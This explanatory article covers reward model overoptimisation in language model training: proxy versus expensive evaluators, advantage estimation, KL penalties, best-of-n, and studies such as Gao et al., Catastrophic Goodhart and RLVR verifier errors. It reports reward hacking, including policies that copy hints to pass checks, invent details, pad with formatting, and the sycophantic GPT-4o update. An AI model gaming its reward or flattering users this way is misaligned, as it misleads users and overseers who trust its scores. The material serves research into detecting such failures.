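# Detecting reward model overoptimisation with cheap and expensive evaluators

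## Training a policy on a cheap reward with an expensive check in reserve

Reward model overoptimisation occurs in reinforcement learning when a model's training score keeps rising while the quality the score is meant to measure stalls or falls. It arises mostly in post-training, when developers adjust a language model that already writes fluently towards the answers people want. A large run needs feedback on millions of responses, and careful human review of that many costs too much. Developers therefore train on a cheap substitute, usually the output of a second neural network (the reward model), and hold a slower, more trusted evaluation in reserve.

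The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The proxy reward is the cheap score that training maximises, which comes from a reward model or a weak automatic test, such as a handful of unit tests for a program. An expensive check is a more trusted evaluation of the same response by human review, a strong language model acting as judge, or a full test suite. The gap is the proxy reward minus the expensive check's score, with both on a common scale. A hack is a response that the cheap evaluator accepts and the expensive check rejects.

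A measurement can depend heavily on how hacks are scored. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

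### One training step

A step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy samples one or more responses to each, the cheap evaluator gives every response a proxy reward, and the training code converts the rewards into advantages. An advantage is the amount by which a response scored above or below the baseline for its prompt. The optimiser then changes the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable. For a prompt x with responses yᵢ and advantages Aᵢ, it moves the weights θ in the direction

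Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x),

where πθ(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response. The next step samples fresh responses from the altered policy, and the loop repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

The size of an advantage determines how strongly training reinforces a response, and it depends only on the proxy reward, not on true quality. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that methods without a separate network for predicting rewards usually give every token of a response the same advantage. If a correct answer scores well partly because of its padding, training reinforces the padding along with the answer.

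### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The usual raw material for a reward model is a set of comparisons. In each one a reviewer has read two responses to the same prompt and marked the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links such choices to scores. If the two responses have scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the probability that a reviewer prefers the first is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

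Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88.

Developers normally build the reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

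−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where y_c is the response that the reviewer chose and y_r the one that the reviewer rejected. A pair in which the chosen response leads by one point adds 0.31 to the loss. If it trails by one point, the pair adds 1.31.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so a proxy reward of 6 means nothing on its own, and a response that scores 6 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 4 on another. Computing the gap between the reward model and the expensive check therefore requires putting their scores on a common scale first.

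The comparisons also cover only a small fraction of what a policy could write. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central difficulty of learned rewards, because a flexible reward model can fit limited data in many ways, and the data do not determine which of them is right for unfamiliar responses.

### Scoring a response against its group

Computing an advantage requires a baseline, which Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict. Two popular alternatives sample several responses to the same prompt and compute the baseline from their rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation.

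Suppose a prompt asks when a treaty took effect, and the policy writes four responses. The reward model overrates the long, confident, wrong answer. The scores in this example are invented.

| Response | Proxy reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage | Expensive check's score | RLOO advantage from the expensive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: off topic | 1 | −1.07 | −2.67 | 1 | −0.67 |
| B: vague | 2 | −0.53 | −1.33 | 2 | +0.67 |
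| C: short and correct | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | +2.00 |
| D: long and wrong | 6 | +1.60 | +4.00 | 0 | −2.00 |

The mean proxy reward is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so GRPO gives D an advantage of (6 − 3) / 1.87 = 1.60. RLOO uses the mean of the other rewards, 1, 2 and 3, as D's baseline, so D's advantage is 6 − 2 = 4.

D's hack inflates its reward, which raises the baseline and distorts the advantage of every response in the group. C gets no reinforcement, even though the reward model scored it exactly as the expensive check did. B's advantage goes from mildly positive to negative.

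*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that GRPO's division enlarges the advantages on prompts where all responses score nearly alike. If the four proxy rewards had been 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05, GRPO would have produced the same advantages as in the table, while RLOO's largest would have been 0.04. A difference of a few hundredths of a point may be only reward model error, but GRPO gives it as much weight as a large difference.

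### The KL penalty and best-of-n

Training on preferences usually includes a counterweight that keeps the policy near its starting point. In the standard form, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes out, the policy π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat.

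If training has raised the probability of response D from one in a million to one in a thousand, the natural logarithm of that increase is 6.9. With β at 0.05, the penalty therefore subtracts about 0.35 points from D's reward of 6, which still leaves D well ahead of C. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so a move towards a better answer is penalised as much as an equally long move towards a hack.

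RLOO implementations typically subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages, whereas standard GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Many adaptations of this code for reasoning models now turn the penalty off. Without the penalty, engineers can still log the KL divergence if they keep a copy of the starting model, but nothing in the objective limits it.

Best-of-n optimises for the proxy reward without any training. It draws n responses from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which is D in the treaty example. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence of the selected responses' distribution from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 4.55 nats for n = 256. Experimenters can therefore set the amount of optimisation by choosing n.

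### The ladder of evaluators

Evaluators differ by several orders of magnitude in speed and in the compute they use. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, use the least compute. *PAIR* (2026), a method for training agents that act over many turns, computes a reward from stored activations in about 0.2 milliseconds. In its compute analysis, 20,000 such rewards take a few seconds in total, compared with roughly 2.8 GPU-hours for a language model acting as judge. An ordinary reward model falls between the two because it runs a full network over the prompt and response but doesn't generate text.

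A strong judge costs cents per judgement rather than fractions of a cent. In *D&A* (2026), where vision-language models score recordings of robots, each judgement took 24 to 58 seconds and cost 1.5 to 6 cents, depending on the model. Judging a short text should cost less than judging video. Delay can matter as much as price. *RubricEM* (2026) trained a policy on a judge's rubric scores, and its main run made 256 scoring calls per batch. Calls to outside services limited the pace, so the team used two machines instead of four for 13 of the run's 20 days.

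Judges that can search the web, full test suites and human reviewers are more expensive than a plain judge. The cost of a test suite depends on the program under test.

Prasad and colleagues estimated what a more expensive evaluator would have cost in their own project. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to retract or correct false claims in its answers, using rewards that came largely from probes on a frozen copy of the model. The alternative was to have Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, grade every attempt with the help of web search. Training took 300 steps of 32,768 rewards each, or about 9.8 million rewards. At $35 per thousand searches, the Gemini judge would have cost $344,064. The actual reward pipeline ran for 12.43 hours on 128 processors at $2.40 per processor-hour and cost $3,818, about one ninetieth as much.

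Both figures are incomplete. The larger one covers only search fees and leaves out the judge's computation and delays, although better rewards might also have allowed a shorter run. The smaller one leaves out the cost of the labels. The probes were trained on Gemini's verdicts on a smaller set of examples, so the team had to pay for the expensive evaluator before it could build the cheap one. At the same prices, sending one response in a hundred to the searching judge as an audit during training would have cost about $3,440, nearly as much as the whole cheap pipeline.

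Using more computation does not guarantee that an evaluator has higher fidelity, which is how closely it tracks the quantity of interest. The team also had Gemma grade its own corrections on a scale from 1 to 10, which takes more computation than running a probe. With best-of-256, selection by the probes handled false claims correctly nearly 15 percentage points more often than selection by Gemma's grades. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on such grades made more false claims than before.

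### What counts as overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. To diagnose it, a developer needs to plot both over the course of training, because the proxy reward also rises when training is succeeding, and bad outputs can have other causes.

Every reward model misjudges some responses, so its scores can differ from the expensive evaluator's even without overoptimisation. If these errors have no consistent direction, they largely cancel across a batch, and learning slows while the average gap between the two scores stays about the same. Under overoptimisation the average gap widens, because the policy writes more and more of the responses that the reward model overrates. Noise can lead to overoptimisation when the errors are repeatable. A policy can't learn to exploit an error that changes randomly at each scoring,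 but a fixed reward model makes the same error whenever a similar response comes up, so training can reinforce the responses that benefit from it.

Unstable training comes from optimiser settings. When Prasad and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning as a comparison, a learning rate of 0.00003 led to a model that often produced gibberish, while a rate of 0.000006 did not. In reinforcement learning, this kind of collapse usually lowers the proxy reward or makes it fluctuate. But if the reward model scores the gibberish highly, the collapse is itself overoptimisation. A known example is the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

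When a policy has merely stopped improving, both curves are flat. It may have run out of useful signal, and more training wastes money but doesn't make the policy worse.

Overoptimisation is easily confused with overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimised policy still scores well on new prompts if the same reward model is used. Testing on held-out prompts therefore doesn't detect overoptimisation unless a different evaluator scores the responses.

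Lambert describes a case from production in *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything a user said, and withdrew it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards during reinforcement learning. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in comparison tests. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression before release.

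### Gold rewards in experiments

To study overoptimisation, researchers need to measure quality at many points along a run, and human judgement is too expensive for this, so they use a model instead. In the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), as Lambert describes it, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stands in for human preferences and labels a set of comparisons. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from those labels, and the policy trains against only one of these smaller models, the proxy. The researchers then score the policy with both the proxy and the large model, whose score is the gold reward. The gap between the two scores shows the proxy's error at every stage of optimisation.

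Anthropic used a related method that starts from human data. Its researchers split a set of preference comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, ran reinforcement learning against one model and scored the policy with both. Comparing the scores can expose errors specific to one half of the data, but not biases shared by both halves. If reviewers favoured long answers throughout, for example, both models will reward length.

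Gold rewards have a similar limitation. The gold model applies one fixed standard, while human reviewers disagree with one another and change their minds. The gold model is also the same kind of network as the proxies, so it may share some of their weaknesses, and a bad answer that both models score highly counts as good. The setup also leaves out the gap between what people want and what their recorded comparisons express, which causes part of a real reward model's error. Lambert therefore treats the gold setup as another proxy and expects real models to diverge somewhat differently.

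The same caution applies when a strong judge supplies the reference. Prasad and colleagues report that their complete system, with best-of-32 selection, reduced false claims by 58%. Gemini counted the false claims and had also labelled the data for the probes. To test Gemini's judgments, the team checked over 500 random examples by hand and repeated the web searches independently.

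## How optimisation separates the proxy reward from true quality

Optimisation can widen the gap between proxy reward and true quality by selecting responses that the reward model happens to score too highly, by moving the policy towards kinds of text that the preference data do not cover, or by teaching the policy to produce a feature that the reward model overvalues.

### Lucky errors, unfamiliar text and overvalued features

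Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus an independent random error. The response with the highest proxy reward out of many then probably has above-average quality and also an error in its favour. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with proxy reward c is

c × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If true quality and noise have equal variances, a response with a proxy reward of 4 has a true quality of 2 on average, and the other 2 is noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the formula for this average and call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. In this model, average quality keeps rising with the proxy reward, but more slowly, so this kind of noise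 can widen the gap between them but can't make quality fall.

The proxy reward can diverge from true quality on text unlike the reward model's training data. If the longer answer in the recorded comparisons was usually better because it was more complete, the reward model may learn that extra length always helps. That rule works while the policy writes answers of ordinary length. Once training pushes answers well beyond that, more length adds nothing or does harm, but the proxy reward still goes up. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

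A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Well-informed answers tend to contain specific names and dates, so these details predict quality in the comparisons, but a policy can invent them without becoming better informed. The policy can produce such a feature on every prompt, unlike a lucky error. Best-of-n can only select responses that already have the feature, whereas reinforcement learning makes the feature more common with each step.

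The rise and fall of quality appears only in averages over many prompts, and the result on a single prompt can look erratic. One prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiments was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, best-of-n returned "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it returned a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With n = 30,000, it returned a description of a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55, the highest of the three.

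### The fitted curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The team measured those averages with the gold-reward design from the previous section. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth as a test set, and trained proxies of different sizes on the rest. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. The team optimised it against each proxy by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty, and shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

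The curves use the distance d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward R followed

R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a describes how quickly gold reward grows with distance, and b describes how quickly that growth wears off. Both must be fitted separately for each optimisation method. No theory predicts the two formulas, which Gao and colleagues chose because they fitted the data better than the alternatives. However, the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

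The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d* = a / (2b), with a height of a² / (4b).

(One caption in the paper labels a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Gold reward returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b log d, which gives

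d* = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b · exp(a/b − 1).

With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.3, the best-of-n peak is at d = 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, which corresponds to a divergence of 2.78 nats. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at n of about 43, by the formula in the previous section.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
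| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gold reward curve is nearly flat around its peak. Between n = 16 and n = 256, the gold reward stays within 0.06 of its maximum, so a developer with noisy measurements would struggle to locate the peak. The proxy reward doesn't help locate it, because it keeps rising roughly in proportion to d.

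With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = 10.3, or a KL divergence of 106 nats. This peak depends heavily on the ratio a/b. Lowering b from 0.30 to 0.25 moves the best-of-n peak from 1.67 to 2.00, but it moves the reinforcement learning peak from 10.3 to 20.1. In runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d was roughly proportional to training time. A small error in b could therefore double the estimate of how long training can safely continue.

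Larger reward models delayed the decline in true quality. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted every model size and only b shrank as size increased, so true quality peaked later and at a higher level. Gao and colleagues interpret b mainly as the loss in true quality from leaving the region that the training data cover. They interpret the amount by which a falls below the slope of the proxy reward as the loss from selecting outputs that the proxy overrates by chance. They did not test this interpretation separately.

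More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size barely beat guessing, which has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons brought it to 0.655. The team noted that some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted the finding that all sizes share this threshold, so 2,000 may be peculiar to this setup.

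In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it was better to begin with. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any KL divergence, the penalised policy had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, although the team warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

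KL divergence also can't be compared directly between optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same reward, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. A limit in nats that was safe for best-of-n therefore can't be applied to a reinforcement learning run.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can keep the policy where the reward model is accurate depends partly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−kx) for every positive k.

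Their main argument constructs a policy that defeats the penalty. Take all responses with a proxy reward above a high threshold t, raise their combined probability to c/t, and scale down everything else. A fraction c/t of responses now scores at least t, which adds about c or more to the average reward. For large t, the cost in KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(reward > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. The average reward can therefore rise by any chosen amount with almost no KL divergence.

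In an invented example, the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³, and c is 10. At a threshold of 100, which one response in a million exceeds, the policy must produce such responses a tenth of the time, and the divergence is about 1.06 nats. At a threshold of 10,000, it must exceed the threshold once in a thousand responses, and the divergence is 0.02 nats. If the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x) instead, the divergences at the same two thresholds and frequencies are 9.7 and 10.0 nats. The penalty works in the exponential case because extreme responses are so improbable that producing them even occasionally leads to a large KL divergence.

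In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward even when its KL divergence from the starting policy is near zero. If true quality has a light tail, such a policy must have nearly the same average quality as the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed penalty, the authors think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing. They worry more about a hard cap on the divergence. Under a cap, a policy that already earns most of its reward from rare hacks gains more by making those hacks more extreme, even though this lowers ordinary quality, than by improving its other answers.

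Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the quality of the best policy without limit. This can fail if error and quality are not independent. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes large errors on responses of middling quality but none on very good or very bad ones. The errors have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality. Selecting for extreme scores still returns middling responses, because very high scores come from large errors more often than from exceptional quality.

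To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. The distribution of Starling's scores was approximately normal on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model but ambiguous on random strings of tokens. The team then used an adversarial search to find strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward. Both models' rewards therefore looked light-tailed, although a stronger search might have found higher rewards.

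These tests leave Gao's curves unexplained, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not make quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so the features that inflate the score also make the response worse. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the heavy-tailed case. This can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading, but it is natural for tasks that a response either passes or fails.

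### When a pass/fail reward rises and correctness falls

A bounded reward still allows hacks to spread. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check gives each response a 1 or a 0. They assume that the check accepts every correct response, so that its only mistakes are hacks. Let p be the fraction of responses that pass and q the hacked share, the fraction of passing responses that are hacks. The average reward is p, and the fraction of correct responses is

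C = p(1 − q).

Writing p′, q′ and C′ for the rates of change during training, the product rule gives

C′ = (1 − q)p′ − p q′.

The first term is the correctness gained because more responses pass. The second is the correctness lost because more of the passes are hacks. Correctness falls exactly when

p q′ > (1 − q)p′.

Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share of passing responses rises from 20% to 35%. The reward curve shows a gain of ten points, but correct responses fall from 48% to 45.5% of the total. If the hacked share had reached only 30%, correct responses would have risen to 49%.

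Moya and colleagues describe training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously along the exact gradient g of the pass rate. The reward's rate of change, p′, then equals the squared length of g, so the reward never falls. Correctness can change only if g is not zero, so the reward is strictly rising whenever correctness is falling. They conclude in Proposition 3.1 that a run contains a stretch of rising reward and falling correctness if and only if the inequality holds at some moment during training.

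What makes the hacked share grow? Divide the responses into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make the group more likely. The pass rate is the combined probability of G and H, so

g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H].

All probabilities add up to one, so g also equals −(1 − p)s_N. Multiplying the first expression by 1 − p, the second by p, and adding them gives

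g = p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H − s_N].

The log odds of a hack among passing responses, z = log(q / (1 − q)), rise and fall with q, and they change at the rate (s_H − s_G) · g. Substituting for g produces Proposition 3.2:

z′ = p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The hacked share grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is positive. Its first term, which Moya and colleagues call correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. Suppose rejected programs often print their results in the wrong format, correct programs usually get the format right, and hacks always do because they print a fixed answer. Training the policy to use the right format then favours hacks the most. The term can also be negative, in which case learning to be correct pushes the hacked share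 down.

The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the passes, so training reinforces them more strongly as that share grows.

In the simplest policy, with one response in each group and one adjustable weight per response, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. The hacked share grows if it starts above one half and shrinks if it starts below. Real networks share weights between responses, which shifts the threshold. In a slightly richer simulation, correctness fell from the start when hacks initially made up half of the passing responses. When they initially made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising.

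Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a string of digits according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the check by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its answers on test prompts passed the check and 2.2% were correct. The experiment made hacking easy on purpose, so it indicates how far the proxy can diverge from true quality, not how often it does. Better logging would not have helped, because Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to tell from the training record alone which passes are hacks.

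### Runs in which gold reward levels off

In newer experiments with learned reward models, the gold reward has levelled off rather than declined as it did in Gao's. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, against proxies built from the same two base models. Each of the four combinations ran for 600 steps of RLOO, with three random seeds and a KL penalty of β = 0.005. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Two language model judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of a set of comparison pairs.

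The team measured every reward in standard deviations of a common set of responses and computed a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

An index of 0 means that gold reward rose as much as proxy reward, 1 means that it did not rise, and a value above 1 means that it fell. The index compares gains rather than the gap itself because proxies overrated responses from their own model family by about 0.1 standard deviations even before optimisation. The team left the index undefined for proxy gains below 0.25, where the ratio becomes unstable.

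By step 600, the index had reached between 0.41 and 0.66, meaning that 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. In one run of the Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the later proxy gain was unmatched. The index in that run rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. In all four combinations, gold reward ended no more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

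Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which Gao's main runs lacked. Single runs with other penalties fit that explanation. The drop from the peak was 0.067 with a penalty of 0.001 and at most 0.007 with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. But the policies still moved far from their starting points, ending between 112 and 261 nats away. The curve is also so level near its peak that the runs may have stopped too early to show a decline.

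Responses to some kinds of prompts can get much worse while the average score stays flat. The team tested the policies on 300 factual questions and on 300 requests for details of nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things.

| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
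| Qwen | before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy answered almost every question and made up what they didn't know, while those trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and instead explained how to look up the answer. Gold reward did not show a collapse because the ordinary evaluation prompts rarely included such questions.

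The proxies' scores largely account for the difference. On responses from before reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them 0.80 to 1.12 lower. The Llama proxy scored the two about equally in the Qwen policy's responses, but scored invented details 0.56 higher in the Llama policy's responses. The Llama policy still largely stopped inventing details, so the initial scores don't fully predict how a policy will change.

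The gold reward strongly disfavoured agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, but each proxy scored agreement and disagreement about the same. This kind of sycophancy was common before training and did not increase, since a policy gains no reward from producing more of a fault that the proxy ignores.

The team also removed formatting from the responses and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the increase in the gap for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, but at most 4% with the Llama proxy. Best-of-n showed no such effect, which suggests that the policy learned to use this formatting during training. Greater length was associated with 14% to 30% of the increase, depending on the combination, but this estimate is only a correlation and overlaps with the effect of formatting.

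As in Gao's experiments, more training data helped. With best-of-64, where a capture index is available for several amounts of data, the average index fell from 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000. All of these policies and proxies had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the evidence for larger models is only indirect. In three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, formatting became more common during preference training.

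### Why accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide

The accuracy of the two proxies did not predict the very different habits that policies learned from them. Each proxy picked the response with the higher gold reward in 79.8% of held-out pairs, and their correlations with gold reward were nearly the same, at 0.713 and 0.708. If the gap between proxy and gold reward came only from lucky, normally distributed errors, a gain of one standard deviation in proxy reward would raise gold reward by about 0.71 standard deviations, and the capture index would be roughly 0.3 in every run. The actual index values were higher and varied with the policy.

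A proxy's accuracy gives some information about how well its policy will perform. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, and compared each proxy's accuracy with how much of the possible gold reward its policy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly, but proxies of similar accuracy led to quite different outcomes. Random label reversals mostly vary the amount of error and not its kind, so this design probably overstates how well accuracy predicts performance.

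Among good reward models, the relationship between benchmark accuracy and policy quality can disappear. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong on-policy reward models, meaning ones that match the policy being trained. Their accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%, but the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on later tests. The least accurate reward model produced the best policy. That order may be chance, given only eight models and such close scores, but a 13-point difference in accuracy had no visible benefit.

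The same weakness appears in methods without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and the policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, for DPO and a related method, SLiC, the accuracy of this implied reward had little or no correlation with the policy's performance. A third method, IPO, showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

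This is partly because accuracy counts every comparison equally, whereas optimisation concentrates on the responses with the highest scores. Two reward models might each misjudge one pair in five, but the first errs at random on close calls, while the second always prefers an answer with a fabricated citation. They have the same accuracy, but a policy can exploit the second on every prompt. Accuracy also ignores the size of an error, which affects how strongly training reinforces the response.

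A benchmark also uses a fixed set of responses, and training moves the policy away from them. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy best predicted the results of PPO when it was measured on telling excellent responses from middling ones. For best-of-n, which optimises less strongly, accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones was more useful.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, recommend improving reward model tests by pairing responses that differ in little besides correctness, making several comparisons per prompt, and drawing the responses from many different models. But they also found that benchmarks that tracked the degree of overoptimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting performance on some downstream tasks.

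## Warning signs that need no expensive check

A reward model's benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how a policy will exploit it, so developers also look for warning signals during training. They can compute several of these from reward models, the policy and its outputs, without any expensive checks. Each signal estimates where the proxy reward is likely to be wrong, rather than measuring true quality, and works only if the proxy's errors are of a particular kind.

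### Disagreement among reward models

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons should agree on responses that resemble the training data. On unfamiliar responses, the data do not determine the score, so random differences in training cause the models to disagree. A wide spread of scores therefore suggests that the proxy reward is partly arbitrary.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. They then compared three ways of turning the scores R₁ to R_k into one reward:

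mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k,

worst case = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k,

variance-penalised = mean − λ × variance.

Suppose four reward models give a response 2 points and a fifth gives it 7. Its mean score is 3, so it ranks above a response that all five models score at 2.5. But its lowest score is 2, and its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalised reward is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules therefore both choose the second response, which scores 2.5 under either rule because the models agree on it.

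With best-of-n, the gold reward did not decline under either conservative rule, even at n = 12,500 and with a quarter of the training labels reversed. Under the plain mean, it declined when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with up to about 30% more gold reward than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when they were noisy. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which reduced the gold reward considerably.

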